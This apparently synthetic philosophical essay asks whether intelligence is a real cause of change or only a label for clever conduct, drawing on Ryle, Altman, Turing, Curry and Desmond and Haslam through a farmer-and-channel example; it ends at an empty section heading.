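# Is intelligence a real driver of change, or only a name for acting intelligently?

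## What is being asked, and the four answers

People usually call someone intelligent who learns quickly, reasons well and overcomes obstacles. They also talk about intelligence as a force in history that built cities and won wars. Philosophers, psychologists and biologists disagree about whether intelligence really is such a force. Some think it is a property of people, and perhaps of other systems, that has effects of its own. Others think the word is only another way to describe clever behaviour, or the impression that behaviour makes on an observer.

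In an invented case, a farmer owns a dry valley, and a stream runs past the head of it behind a low bank. One autumn she notices that at one bend the stream lies slightly higher than the valley floor. She cuts through the bank there, piles stones across the stream to turn the water, and spends three weeks digging a channel steep enough to keep the water moving but not so steep that the water tears out the sides. By the next summer the valley is green.

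The digging obviously changed the valley. If a landslip had opened the bank at the same bend, the water would still have run downhill and the grass would have come up just as well. The farmer's neighbours credit her intelligence, since anyone can dig but nobody before her had dug there. The farmer says she copied what her grandmother did on another farm, using a spade from the village smith and a trick her uncle taught her for checking levels with a trough of water. All of these explanations are sensible, and it isn't clear that they compete. The digging is an event and the know-how is a stock of things learned from other people, but it is much harder to say what sort of thing her intelligence is, if it is a thing at all.

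### Four questions that sound like one

"Is intelligence a real driver of change?" runs together at least four questions, and a person can answer them in different combinations.

- What does the word "intelligence" refer to? The neighbours may be picking out something in the farmer's head, or a pattern in how she works, or nothing much beyond their own admiration.
- Does citing it explain the act? "She dug at the bend because she is intelligent" has the form of an explanation. But if calling her intelligent only means that she does things like digging at the bend, the sentence goes round in a circle.
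- Is it one capacity or many? The farmer read a slope well. It is a further matter whether the same ability makes her good at bargaining over wool or learning a language.
- Does more of it produce more change? A cleverer farmer might have found a better bend. She would still have had one stream's worth of water.

Answering one of these questions settles less about the others than people tend to assume. Bad weather can ruin a harvest even though "weather" covers frost, wind, drought and hail, so a word can be part of a true explanation without naming a single thing. A property can also be real and make no difference to the outcome, as the colour of a farmer's eyes makes no difference to the harvest. And someone can accept that one farmer's intelligence explains why one valley is green while doubting that a county full of cleverer farmers would be greener.

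### Disposition, causal basis, difference-maker

Much of the argument turns on three terms from philosophy, all of which have homely examples.

A disposition is a property that we define by what its bearer would do in given conditions. The stock example, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), is a glass that would shatter if someone struck it. The glass is fragile even if it never breaks. We use "intelligent" in a similar way. Bertrand Russell compared it to "brittle" in *What is mind?*, saying that we call a man intelligent even while he sleeps, provided that he would show intelligence in suitable circumstances.

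The simplest analysis of a disposition is a conditional: a thing is disposed to do M in condition C if and only if it would do M if C came about. But a glass wrapped in packing material would not break if struck, and most people still want to call it fragile. Philosophers say that the packing masks the disposition. Some defenders of the simple analysis reply that the wrapped glass has only the disposition to break when struck without its packing. The same puzzle arises for people. A farmer with a high fever would find no bend in any stream, yet it seems wrong to conclude that she is unintelligent while she is ill.

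A glass can also be more fragile than a mug, and "would break if struck" does not capture that difference. Manley and Wasserman, whose proposal the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, suggest that the more fragile thing is the one that would break in a larger share of the possible cases of striking. Applied to the farmer, "more intelligent" would mean roughly "would solve the problem in more of the situations she might have faced". That is a reasonable first approximation of what people mean. But critics of the original proposal object that nobody has a good way to count the possible cases or decide how much each should weigh, and the same problem applies here.

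The causal basis of a disposition is the underlying structure that causes it to manifest. McKitrick (1999), in *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, describes it as the properties of a fragile glass that help cause it to shatter, which in practice means how its molecules hold together. In the magnet, the basis is the alignment of its atoms' tiny magnetic fields. People could tell fragile pots from tough ones long before anyone knew any chemistry, and the neighbours can likewise judge the farmer intelligent while knowing nothing about her brain.

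Philosophers dispute how a disposition relates to its basis. Armstrong held that the two are identical, so that fragility is the molecular structure that plays a certain causal role. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson held that a disposition is a second-order property, the property of having some basis or other that plays that role. If Armstrong's account applies to intelligence, then the farmer's intelligence is some organisation of her brain, and it guided the spade. On the rival account, the brain organisation guided the spade, and to call her intelligent is to say that she has something or other inside her that plays such a role. It is then fair to ask whether her intelligence did anything that its basis had not already done.

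A difference-maker is a factor whose change, with other factors held fixed, would change the outcome. For example, a light switch's position makes a difference to whether the light is on, but its color doesn't. In *An Analysis of Difference Making*, McHugh (2024) tests for a difference-maker by comparing the factor's presence with its absence and checking whether something is true in one case that is not true in the other. The idea that causes are difference-makers goes back at least to the philosopher David Lewis in 1973, as Andreas and Günther note in *The Epochetic Analysis of Causation Compared to Counterfactual Accounts*.

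The clause about other factors rules out cases where something else produces the outcome. A falling barometer goes with storms, but nobody can bring on a storm by pushing the needle down, because air pressure governs both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* uses this example to distinguish a reading that tracks an outcome from a factor that produces it. Similarly, a survey of a hundred valleys might show that the cleverest farmers work the greenest ones. That would be weak evidence that intelligence made the valleys green if clever farmers mostly come from families rich enough to buy land by the water. An experiment can also mislead if the experimenter's act affects the outcome by a second route. For example, patients may recover because someone gave them a pill, even though the drug in it does nothing. Schooling that made the farmer more intelligent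 and also introduced her to a lender would raise the same problem.

A person can cause something that would have happened without her, and this will matter when people assign credit. Suppose a neighbour had spotted the same bend and would have dug the same channel a week later. The farmer's digging still caused the valley to turn green, but the valley would have turned green without it. Philosophers call this preemption. In *Mackie Remixed*, Strevens (2007) grants that when a backup cause is ready, there is a sense in which the actual cause makes no difference to whether the effect occurs, but he adds that there is another sense in which it does.

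### What each side would tell the farmer

There are four main answers to the question of what intelligence is. The first two below are deflationary views, on which "intelligence" is only a name for intelligent behaviour or for our judgement of it.

On the adverbial view, intelligence is a way of acting, not something that produces the act. "Intelligently" describes how a person acts, as "carefully" does. The usual source is Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949). According to a summary in *The Philosophers' Magazine*, Ryle held that a person's intelligence is nothing apart from her abilities and dispositions. On this view, the farmer did one thing, digging, and she did it intelligently: she checked the slope as she went and would have changed her route if she had hit rock.

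On the attribution view, whether something counts as intelligent depends partly on who is judging it. The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, call intelligence a label that people apply to a mix of separate traits, often when a success surprises them. The farmer's neighbours, who had never seen a channel, call her brilliant, but nobody would remark on the same three weeks of digging in a village where every child learns to cut channels.

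Realists hold that intelligence is a natural property of a system that helps to cause what the system does. Ned Block argued that behaviour is only evidence of intelligence, which depends on the processing behind the behaviour. On this view, something in the farmer's brain let her work out where the water would go before she dug, and without it she would have dug somewhere else or not at all.

On the outside-nature view, intelligence is a kind of cause that natural processes do not contain and could not produce. The ancient Greek thinker Anaxagoras held an early version, in which mind set the cosmos in order. Rain, rock and gravity acted on the valley for ten thousand years, and it stayed dry. On this view, the farmer added a different kind of cause.

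These positions are less opposed than they look. Suppose a second farmer has an identical valley and digs just as hard for the same three weeks, but digs wherever the soil is soft. His valley stays brown. The difference comes from how each farmer dug, and someone who holds the adverbial view can consistently say so. Similarly, we can say that careful drivers have fewer crashes without treating carefulness as a component of the car.

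Daniel Dennett's essay *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind* gives a similar example, a bank balance. Having money in the bank means that the bank is disposed to honour your cheques up to a limit, give you cash from its machines, charge you at certain rates, and so on indefinitely. How the bank keeps track of all this is a separate question, one of "wires and pulleys". No object in the vault is your balance, but having a balance still makes a great difference. Someone could likewise say that the farmer's intelligence is a set of dispositions, that these matter to the valley, and that their basis is a question for people who study brains. A realist might reply that the question about brains is the interesting one. The two may then agree on every fact about how the channel was dug and still disagree about which part of the explanation to call "intelligence".

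The attribution view can also allow for effects, though this looks harder because an observer's admiration doesn't cause the behaviour being admired. Desmond and Haslam grant that the things people call intelligence transformed humans from weak apes into the most lethal of predators. They credit this change to the separate capacities, which people then group under one label. A modest realist holds a similar view. Astral Codex Ten's *We're Not Platonists, We've Just Learned The Bitter Lesson* (2023), a blog essay, treats intelligence the way most people treat strength, as a useful word for abilities that tend to rise and fall together, with no need for a hidden essence. The two positions differ mainly over whether the abilities do rise and fall together, and whether they would do so without an observer.

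The outside-nature view is the one that is hard to reconcile with the others in this way. Its defenders can agree with realists that the farmer's intelligence had effects, but they deny that any arrangement of brain cells could have produced that intelligence.

### Where the noun carries weight

Forecasts rely heavily on the idea that intelligence drives change. In an intelligence explosion, a system clever enough to improve itself would become cleverer, and so be able to improve itself again. Astral Codex Ten defends the coherence of this idea by comparing it to steroids in a box that only a strong person can open. Someone with enough strength can get more, and nothing mystical is involved. The essay claims only that an explosion is a coherent idea, and leaves open whether one will occur. That caution is easy to lose because the noun "intelligence" makes it easy to think of a single quantity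 that produces more of everything as it increases. If the word covers several abilities, a forecaster has to say which of them will grow. And if there are few ways to use intelligence in a given setting, adding more may eventually stop making a difference.

Who gets credit also depends on the answer. The farmer deserves the praise if intelligence changed the valley, but her grandmother and her uncle have a claim to it if learned know-how did. Desmond and Haslam describe archaeologists as similarly tempted to credit the whole success of the species to a single trait. More than praise is at stake because, as Cave argues in *Intelligence*, calling someone intelligent or unintelligent has always also been a judgement on what that person is allowed to do.

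A beaver that dams a stream can turn dry ground into wet meadow, but people who call the farmer intelligent hesitate to say the same of the beaver. Writers who doubt that intelligence is a thing disagree about such cases. The artist James Bridle, in a passage reproduced in The Marginalian's *Ways of Being* (2023), writes of many ways of "doing" intelligence and finds it across the tree of life. Desmond and Haslam would rather study how beavers came to build dams than ask whether they have intelligence.

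## Intelligence as a way of acting

The farmer's neighbours watched her cut the bank, pile up the stones and check her levels with a trough of water. Suppose one of them says he saw the digging and the checking, and asks where the intelligence was. Ryle, an Oxford philosopher, thought such questions rest on a confusion. He did not claim to know anything new about minds. He thought teachers, magistrates and novelists already judge other people's wits well enough, and get into trouble only when they try to explain in general terms what they are judging.

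Ryle blamed the trouble on a picture that he traced mainly to Descartes and called "the dogma of the Ghost in the Machine". In this picture, each person has a body that moves in public and a mind that works in private, and words such as "clever" refer to private events that cause the body's movements.

### The category mistake

Ryle thought the picture puts facts about the mind into the wrong logical category. He compared this to the mistake of a visitor to Oxford who sees the colleges, libraries, museums and offices, and then asks where the University is. The visitor expects another thing of the same kind, but the University is the way the things he has already seen are organized. A shopper who listed a left-hand glove, a right-hand glove and a pair of gloves as three purchases would make the same mistake.

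Ryle's cricket example comes closer to intelligence. A foreigner at his first match learns who bowls, who bats and who keeps wicket, and then asks whose job it is to supply the team spirit. No player has that job, because team spirit is roughly the keenness with which the players do the jobs they have. A man who fields keenly is not doing two things. Ryle thought that "intelligently" works in much the same way. On this view, the farmer dug in a certain manner, and there was no further act for the neighbour to miss.

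People who put something in the wrong category also tend to find it mysterious. A student of politics who thinks the British Constitution is another institution, like Parliament or the Home Office, will never find its building and may decide that it is a mysterious, hidden institution. Someone who looks for intelligence as one more of the farmer's activities won't find it either, and may decide that it is hidden inside her.

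These examples show what the mistake would be, but they don't prove that believers in an inner intelligence are making it. A visitor who had seen every college and then asked where the boilers were would be asking a reasonable question. So Ryle needs a reason to think that intelligence is like the University rather than the boilers.

### Two arguments against the hidden cause

Ryle's argument from criteria starts from the fact that people could tell clever from stupid conduct long before philosophers proposed a hidden cause for the difference.

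1. Suppose that "intelligent" means "produced by a mental cause that only its owner can observe".
2. Then nobody could tell whether anyone else's conduct was intelligent.
3. But people do tell, mostly correctly, and they did so before anyone proposed such a cause.
4. So "intelligent" does not mean that.

Premise 2 is the one to challenge. A defender of the hidden cause could say that we infer it, as someone who sees a railway signal move infers that a lever has moved in the signal box. Ryle replies that this works for signals because people can go into signal boxes and see how the levers connect, whereas nobody can go into another person's mind. The defender might add that I could start from my own case, but that would be like inspecting one signal box and drawing conclusions about all of them. If intelligence were a hidden cause, the people we call idiots might be perfectly rational inside,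 and nobody could tell.

This argument is strong against a cause that no onlooker could ever check, but much weaker against one in the brain. As with the fragile pots, people can judge correctly by watching even when something they have never seen causes what they see. We learn from the argument how people apply the word, but not what explains the conduct they apply it to.

Ryle uses the regress argument against a more specific idea, which he calls the intellectualist legend. According to the legend, an act is intelligent because the person first considered what to do and then did it. A chef, for example, would have to recite the recipe to himself before he could cook from it.

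1. Suppose that an act is intelligent only if an intelligent act of planning came first and guided it.
2. Planning is itself an act, and people can do it intelligently or stupidly.
3. So the planning needs earlier intelligent planning behind it, and that needs still earlier planning, without end.
4. Nobody can finish an endless series of plans before starting to act.
5. So nobody could ever act intelligently. But people do, and therefore the supposition is false.

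The trouble arises both in choosing a principle and in applying it. A man about to swim out to someone drowning could recall any of thousands of maxims, or something as irrelevant as a recipe, and it takes sense to think of a relevant one. A soldier who accepts all of Clausewitz's writing on strategy still has to see how it applies to the battle in front of him. If using good sense always required a further principle to guide it, neither man could begin to act.

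Ryle also observes that witty people can't state the rules by which they make jokes, and that people reasoned correctly before Aristotle wrote down rules of reasoning. He grants that we often plan, and that a chess player may need to. But planning can itself be done well or badly, so it can't be what makes a performance intelligent. He concludes that an intelligent performance has "a special procedure or manner, not special antecedents".

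### A disposition with many sides

It is hard to say what makes a way of acting intelligent, because an intelligent act and an unintelligent one can look exactly alike. Ryle describes a clown who trips and tumbles just as a clumsy man does, but on purpose, after much rehearsal and at the right moment. The audience admires the tumble it sees, not a second tumble in the clown's head. A camera could not record his skill separately, but only because a skill is a disposition rather than an event.

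To judge a single act, we have to look at what else the person does and would do. Suppose a soldier hits the bull's eye and we want to know whether it was luck. If he is a good shot, he will get near the centre again when the wind rises or the target moves. If his second shot goes wide, the next few will probably land closer. He will also check his breathing before he fires and be able to tell the man beside him how to allow for the wind. No single sign is decisive, but a few together usually are. A drunk man at a chessboard may make the one move that wrecks his opponent's plan, but the spectators call it luck because most of his moves break the rules and he could not explain this one.

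This is what Ryle means when he replaces inner episodes with "testable explanatory-cum-predictive assertions". Anyone who calls the shot skilful is predicting more good shots, and the prediction can fail. They are also explaining the shot, much as we explain a broken window by saying that the glass was brittle. If a stone hit the window, the impact was the event that broke the glass, and the brittleness of the glass is why the impact had that result.

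Intelligence shows itself in indefinitely many ways, unlike brittleness, which shows itself in roughly one. Jane Austen likewise had to show her heroine acting, speaking and feeling in many different situations to convey her particular pride, because no standard reaction would have summed it up. The earlier comparison with a bank balance fails here, because a bank has to be able to spell out everything it will do for a depositor. As Dennett notes in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Ryle knew better than to define wittiness as a list of responses to stimuli.

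Many dispositions have nothing to do with intelligence, so Ryle distinguishes intelligent dispositions from habits. When we act from pure habit, each performance copies the one before, as when an adult walks down a pavement. A mountaineer crossing icy rocks in a high wind tests his footing, stays ready for a slip and changes his step when he finds one that works better, learning as he goes. A good clock keeps time and a trained seal does its tricks perfectly without applying any standards, whereas an intelligent person applies standards to her own conduct and corrects it when it falls short.

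One objection to this emphasis on learning is that a born clown might trip perfectly at his first attempt, and so be skilful without having learned anything. Bäckström and Gustafsson (2017), in *Skill, Drill, and Intelligent Performance*, answer that Ryle did not require every skill to have been learned. With a skill, it makes sense to ask "When did you learn to do that?", even if the answer is "I never had to". The question makes no sense for a purely automatic response. This reply accounts for the born clown, but it only describes which questions we find natural, and does not explain what about the clown makes this question natural.

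### Altman's correction

Altman, in *The Concept of Intelligence*, agrees with Ryle that we don't need a ghost in the machine but thinks Ryle relied too heavily on dispositions. We mostly use "intelligent" and related words to describe how someone does something on a particular occasion, as in "she is digging intelligently" or "he answered shrewdly." On this account, the adverb is more basic than the adjective, and an "intelligent" person is someone who tends to do things intelligently.

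Part of the dispute is about whether anyone could list the marks of intelligence. Ryle thought "intelligent" was a very open-ended word, like "grocer". A baker bakes, but no single activity of "grocing" makes someone a grocer, and there is no activity of "intelligenting" either. Altman replies that we should look for the marks in how people act instead of in what they do. People can do countless things intelligently, yet this way of acting may have only a handful of marks. He also denies that intelligence is a kind of know-how, since people can use an ability unintelligently. For example, an excellent driver might use all her skill to race a train to a level crossing.

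Altman offers two tests. Under the first, an act is intelligent if and only if it does not come from chance, reflex, tropism, habit or instinct. (A tropism is an automatic turn towards or away from something, as when a plant bends to the light.) Under the second, an act is intelligent if and only if it has at least one of five positive marks. For example, suppose that on the tenth day the water stops halfway down the farmer's channel. She shuts it off at the bank, moves her trough along the bed until she finds a hump, discovers that it is solid rock, and digs a loop around it.

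| Altman's criterion | The loop around the rock |
|---|---|
| Not chance | She searched for the obstruction before she dug. |
| Not reflex | Standing water does not set off digging as a puff of air sets off a blink. |
| Not tropism | Nothing turned her automatically; she changed course after finding rock. |
| Not habit | Until then she had always dug straight on. |
| Not instinct | People have to work out or learn how to route a channel. |
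| Self-corrective flexibility | She found and repaired a fault in her own work. |
| Inventive flexibility | She had never dug a loop before. |
| Several routines in play | She combined damming, levelling and digging. |
| Transfer of a learned routine | She used a levelling trick to find a blockage. |
| A sudden jump in learning, or probable success | She now tests the ground ahead, and later stretches go smoothly. |

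The farmer passes every test, but harder cases reveal problems with the tests. Imagine a man who concludes after a week of reasoning that water will climb a hill if the channel is narrow enough, and then digs uphill. He did not act from chance, reflex, tropism, habit or instinct, so by the first test he dug intelligently. I think the contrast list actually picks out the acts that we can sensibly call either intelligent or stupid. Ryle drew a similar line when he discussed the saying that man is a rational animal. Bäckström and Gustafsson report that he took it to mean that people sometimes fail at things that other animals cannot even fail at.

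The positive list has the opposite weakness of including too much. If probable success is enough, a woman who ties her shoelaces without thinking does so intelligently, although the first test rules her out for acting from habit. Altman can soften the problem because he ties his criteria to the word more loosely than a definition would, but then the lists can no longer settle a disputed case.

The tests also depend on dispositions. To rule out chance, we have to ask what the farmer would have done if the hump had been somewhere else, and Ryle asked the same question about the soldier. But Ryle's own account wasn't purely dispositional. He describes a careful driver who has not foreseen a runaway donkey but is ready for one, and this readiness already shows in how he handles the controls on an empty road. For Ryle, words like "careful" are partly about what is happening and partly about what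 would happen. Bäckström and Gustafsson draw attention to his example of a migrating bird. The bird is doing only one thing, flying south, but we learn more about the flight from "it is migrating" than from "it is flying south".

The disagreement between Ryle and Altman seems to me mostly one of emphasis, and the best version of the adverbial view draws on both. When we say that the farmer dug intelligently, we describe her digging as it happened and also commit ourselves to a claim about how she would have dug in different ground.

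### Whether the regress gets going

Critics have attacked the regress argument more than anything else in these chapters. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson's *Knowing How* (2001) describes Ryle as holding that knowing how to do something is an ability, while knowing that something is the case is a relation between a thinker and a true proposition. Stanley and Williamson think knowing how is a kind of knowing that, so Ryle's regress argument directly threatens their view.

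They respond that the regress needs two premises:

- anyone who does something is using knowledge of how to do it; and
- anyone who uses knowledge of a truth performs a separate act of considering that truth.

Noë (2005) sets out their attack on the two premises in *Against intellectualism*. The first premise looks false in general, since Hannah digests food without knowing how to digest, and she can win a lottery without knowing how to win one. It holds only for the sort of thing people do intentionally. The second premise looks false if considering a truth is something we do intentionally. As the philosopher Carl Ginet pointed out, I can open a door by turning the knob without telling myself, even silently, that turning the knob will open it. We could save the second premise by supposing that the considering happens in us, as digestion does. But then the first premise no longer covers it,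 so it requires no further know-how and the series stops.

Noë objects to both examples. He says that Hannah's digestive system does the digesting, not Hannah, so we can learn nothing about action from that example. Ginet's door, he argues, shows at most that we are not aware of considering the truth about the knob. We might consider it unconsciously, and that could still be an act. This seems to me a weak defence of Ryle. The regress works only if the intellectualist is committed to all these acts of considering, and Noë's reply shows only that they might happen unnoticed.

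A better answer doesn't depend on the person considering what she knows. Tanney (2017), in *Volume Introduction*, summarises this answer, which comes from Will Small's work. Someone may open a door automatically, guided by what she knows about the knob. But she probably knows several ways to open a door, and some would be foolish in this situation. Even if she picks a sensible one, she can carry it out well or badly. Knowing truths about doors doesn't amount to choosing a way or carrying it out. She might also know which way is best in this case, but she would need sense to use that knowledge too. Bäckström and Gustafsson also hold that the regress applies whether a person contemplates what she knows or merely shows it in acting.

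The intellectualist can reply that at some point an automatic mechanism takes over and selects the response. According to Tanney, Small answers that this leaves the original question open, since it doesn't explain how an automatic response helps to make the movement intelligent. It is fair to ask for that explanation, but someone may be able to give one. A clock keeps time because of how its cogs fit together, though no cog keeps time on its own. In the same way, processes that are neither clever nor stupid might add up to clever conduct. The regress rules out the idea that a stock of known truths could by itself make conduct intelligent, but it leaves open the possibility that mechanisms could do so.

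The same critics also deny that know-how is an ability. They argue that a master pianist who loses her arms can no longer play but still knows how. Noë answers that losing her arms is like losing her piano, because she has kept the ability and lost something she needs to use it. This is the same puzzle as the wrapped glass and the feverish farmer. His answer is plausible soon after the accident, but he admits that it becomes less plausible as years pass and we start to think that she has lost the ability itself.

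### What differs in the iron

The philosopher Peter Geach thought Ryle had stopped asking questions too early. In a passage Altman quotes, Geach imagines telling a physicist not to look for any actual difference between magnetised and unmagnetised iron, on the grounds that "magnetised" only means that certain if-then statements have become true of the iron. The physicist would merely be impatient. Geach put Ryle's explanations on a level with Molière's joke that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

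Altman replies that this misrepresents Ryle, who could call glass brittle and still accept that its brittleness has a causal basis. Similarly, someone can treat intelligence as a disposition and still expect it to have a basis in the brain. This reply seems right, and it removes any conflict between the adverbial view and brain science. Geach also gets much of what he wanted, because there is some actual difference between the farmer and the man who digs wherever the soil is soft, and it is reasonable to ask what that difference is.

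Bäckström and Gustafsson defend Ryle more boldly. They accept that scientists may find many kinds of connections between skills and brains, but they doubt that a single underlying state could explain a skill as a physical state might explain fragility. Their reason is that people exercise a skill in such varied ways. Someone who knows how to tie a knot can tie it, teach it, imagine it and spot a bad one. But magnetism also has varied effects. A magnet picks up filings, turns a compass needle and drives a current through a moving wire, and the alignment of its atoms underlies all of these. So the fact that a disposition has varied effects is poor evidence that it lacks a common basis. Finding out whether intelligence has one requires studying people and brains.

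As Dennett explains in *Re-Introducing The Concept of Mind*, Ryle asked what people do and set aside how brains make it possible, apparently trusting that discoveries about the brain would shed little light on his questions. Dennett thinks this might have been true if brains were as simple as banks. Many later philosophers did consider internal processes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gilbert Ryle*, functionalism, which identifies mental states by the roles they play, preserved what was worth keeping in behaviourism. Internal processes matter most if two systems could behave alike but differ in intelligence because of how they produce the behaviour, as with a machine that Ned Block imagined.

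The remaining question is whether intelligence, understood this way, can change anything. Ryle says that when we judge a performance intelligent we are not inquiring into causes. Place (1999), in *Ryle's Behaviorism*, traces Ryle's reluctance to speak of causes here to an assumption that a cause must be an event that happens just before its effect. A pane of glass is brittle for years before a stone hits it, so on that assumption its brittleness can only be a reason why it broke, not a cause. But we needn't accept the assumption. Engineers say that weak steel caused a bridge to collapse, even though the steel had been weak since it was made. Owens (2014) argues that dispositions do explain causally, even though we do not pick out any particular inner state when we ascribe one. If he is right, someone can accept nearly all of Ryle's account and still say that the farmer's intelligence helped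 to turn the valley green.

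## Intelligence as a judgement made by observers

Ryle and Altman looked for intelligence in how the farmer dug and said less about the neighbours who watched her. On the attribution view, the neighbours matter too. If one of them hears that she learned to cut channels from her grandmother, he may stop calling her brilliant, although the channel has not changed. People who hold the attribution view disagree about how much the observer contributes. In the mildest version, he only decides which problems are worth solving. In the strongest, whether she counts as intelligent depends almost entirely on his surprise.

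### Turing's emotional concept

The mathematician Alan Turing gave an early version of this view in "Intelligent Machinery", a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. In its last section, "Intelligence as an emotional concept", he held that how far we regard something as intelligent is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing's properties (quoted in Proudfoot, 2022, *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’*). He thought we have little temptation to imagine intelligence if we can explain and predict what a thing does, or if there seems to be little plan behind it. A wall clock fits the first case, and leaves blowing about a yard fit the second. Turing added that one man might consider a machine intelligent while another did not, because the second man had found out its rules.

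Turing described a small chess experiment. In place of a computer he used a "paper machine", meaning a person who works out each move by following written rules with pencil and paper. The experiment needs three people: A and C, who are rather poor chess players, and B, who operates the paper machine. C plays against an opponent in another room, who is either A or the paper machine, and tries to tell which it is. Turing reported that C may find this quite difficult, and that he had done a less tidy version of the experiment himself. He did not say how many games were played or how many guesses were wrong, so the experiment is better treated as an illustration than as a measurement. It is a good illustration because B and C see the same moves, yet C may think that someone is setting a trap for his bishop while B is adding up points on a sheet of paper.

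So the impression of intelligence depends on what the observer knows. It is less clear that intelligence itself does. Proudfoot rejects two readings of Turing. On the first, he meant only that every judgement is made by someone, but that is true of judgements involving any concept, and Turing wrote as if intelligence were special. On the second, he was warning that our state of mind misleads us. This fits badly with his later imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden human and a hidden computer and tries to tell them apart. The computer does well if it fools the interrogator often enough. The game is a sensible way to find out how the machine strikes people, but it would be an odd way to test the machine's abilities, since one could just set it problems.

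On Proudfoot's reading, our response is part of the concept of intelligence. She takes Turing's criterion to be roughly that a computer is intelligent if, in the actual world, it appears intelligent to an average interrogator in an imitation game with no limits on the topic. This condition is sufficient but not necessary, because Turing allowed that an intelligent machine might fail the game.

The warning is harder to dismiss than she suggests, since people usually call something a "temptation to imagine" when they think it is a mistake. Turing also didn't treat all surprises alike. When he discussed whether machines can originate anything, he admitted that they often surprised him only because he had calculated in a hurry, and he gave them no credit for that. He was more impressed when a machine did something interesting that its teacher had not anticipated, as a good pupil might. To tell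 these surprises apart, we have to look at what the machine did with its lessons as well as how we feel.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, came to a similar view in 1991 after several years of building mobile robots. Each layer of a robot's circuitry produced one kind of behaviour, such as avoiding obstacles, and all the layers ran at once, without a central planner or a central model of the world. An onlooker might see a robot finding its way around an office, but no single part of the robot was responsible for navigation. Brooks also cited Herbert Simon's example of an ant on a beach, whose path is complicated mainly because the beach is. He concluded that we can judge intelligence only from a system's whole behaviour in its surroundings, and that intelligence is "in the eye of the observer".

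The robots are not enough to support this conclusion. A clock keeps time whether or not anyone is watching, even though no single cog does. The example of the ant also suggests that observers can be wrong. Someone who thinks the ant plans an elaborate route can test this by putting it on a smooth table and seeing whether its path straightens out.

### Problems worth solving

In *Street Smarts*, the philosopher Curry (2021) offers a later, milder version of this view, in which to be intelligent is to be comparatively good at solving intellectual problems that an interpreter thinks worth solving. Curry is describing what ordinary people mean when they call someone smart, and he leaves open what psychologists' tests measure.

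His main example comes from a study by Robert Sternberg and Elena Grigorenko in Usenge, Kenya. More than 95% of the children there suffer from parasitic illnesses, and they treat themselves and others with herbal medicines. The researchers tested how well the children knew and could apply these remedies, and also gave them standard tests of abstract reasoning and acquired knowledge. Skill with the remedies did not correlate with abstract reasoning, and it correlated negatively with scores on a vocabulary test in English, the language of the school. Many families in the village did not particularly value formal schooling, and some people refused to take bookish children as apprentices.

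Curry imagines a girl from Usenge whose uncle calls her smart and whom a visiting American teacher calls stupid. He thinks neither is wrong. It is an objective fact that she is intelligent relative to her uncle's idea of an intelligent person, and another that she is unintelligent relative to the teacher's, but there is no single fact about whether she is intelligent. Her ability to pick the right herb exists whatever anyone thinks of it, but whether it counts as intelligence depends on the interpreter.

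The correlations support this argument less than they may seem to. A child who spends her afternoons learning about plants has less time for English, which alone could produce a negative correlation between the two abilities, even if everybody agreed about what intelligence was. The evidence for Curry's relativism is how people use their words for intelligence. The Luo people of Kenya, for example, have separate terms for intelligence based on knowledge, respect, practice and initiative.

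Curry argues that all four can still be translated as "intelligence" because people everywhere use such words to compare how well others solve problems, so they can't apply to just anything. This explanation fits herbal medicine well. It fits the Chewa people of Zambia less well, because he reports that they see obedience and cooperation as central to intelligence. An obedient child may be a great help to her village without being good at solving problems, and perhaps the Chewa word means something a little different from ours.

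Even if Curry is right, intelligence can still have effects. "Tall" works in a similar way. A man can be tall for a jockey and short for a basketball player, but whether he can reach a given shelf doesn't depend on whom we compare him with. Likewise, the girl's remedies may cure her brother even if the teacher still thinks she is dull.

### Surprise

Desmond and Haslam give the observer a larger role. They note that the traits we now group together as intelligence arose at very different times in our ancestry. They think the last ancestors we shared with chimpanzees, some 7 million years ago, already used tools and probably had an advanced grasp of physical cause and effect. Sharp stone tools came around 3.4 million years ago, and some kind of speech between 2 million and 500,000 years ago. Because humans have all these traits, we expect to find them together elsewhere. If a sea otter uses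 a tool, we may half assume that it can also count and plan ahead.

Desmond and Haslam think that people look for intelligence in others because natural selection favoured those who were quick to spot good problem-solvers. An early hominin alone with a leopard had little chance. She could do better by noticing which of her neighbours survived leopards, whether with a pointed stick, a covered pit or a well-organised group, and by copying them or staying close to them.

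They propose that we recognise intelligence through surprise. The brain constantly predicts what will happen and pays attention when it is wrong. When someone achieves something in a way we didn't expect to be possible, we register the mismatch as intelligence. We react the same way to slime moulds that find their way through mazes, and to an octopus named Otto who put out a bright light by squirting water at it. California ground squirrels strike us as clever when they chew shed rattlesnake skin and rub it on their fur, which disguises their scent. The same squirrels strike us as stupid when they freeze in front of a car, though freezing works well against predators that detect movement.

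Finally, we stop seeing behaviour as intelligent when an explanation takes away the surprise. When we learn that ants manage some clever manoeuvre by responding to pheromones, for example, we decide that it wasn't really intelligence. Computer scientists call this the AI effect, after a remark by Larry Tesler: "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet." Chess was once a model of intellectual achievement, but few people treated it as a mark of true intelligence after machines began to beat grandmasters.

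Desmond and Haslam compare intelligence to a rainbow. A rainbow appears only to someone in the right position relative to the sun and the drops, and as coloured bands only to an animal with suitable eyes. People also divide the bands somewhat arbitrarily, as when they disagree about whether turquoise is blue. Desmond and Haslam say that intelligence is real because it is real to us, but that it isn't one thing.

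Their historical step gives little support to the rest. A toolbox may hold tools invented in different centuries, but its contents don't depend on who looks. Their account of surprise also doesn't fit some familiar cases. Nobody is surprised any more when a world chess champion wins, yet people still call the champion intelligent. Their story about leopards assumes there was a real difference to detect, because a tendency to admire certain neighbours could help our ancestors survive only if those neighbours really were better than others at dealing with leopards.

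The AI effect also has a less psychological explanation. Among humans, someone who plays chess well can usually also plan a journey and follow an argument, so chess was reasonable evidence of wider ability. Then engineers built machines that played superb chess and could do nothing else, so it made sense to stop treating chess as evidence of wider ability. Desmond and Haslam make much the same point about language. They call it a sign of a human, and humans are also good at planning. Vanity may still explain some of the change in standards. To find out how much, we need a case in which we can separate fading surprise from new information.

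### The crow that bent a wire

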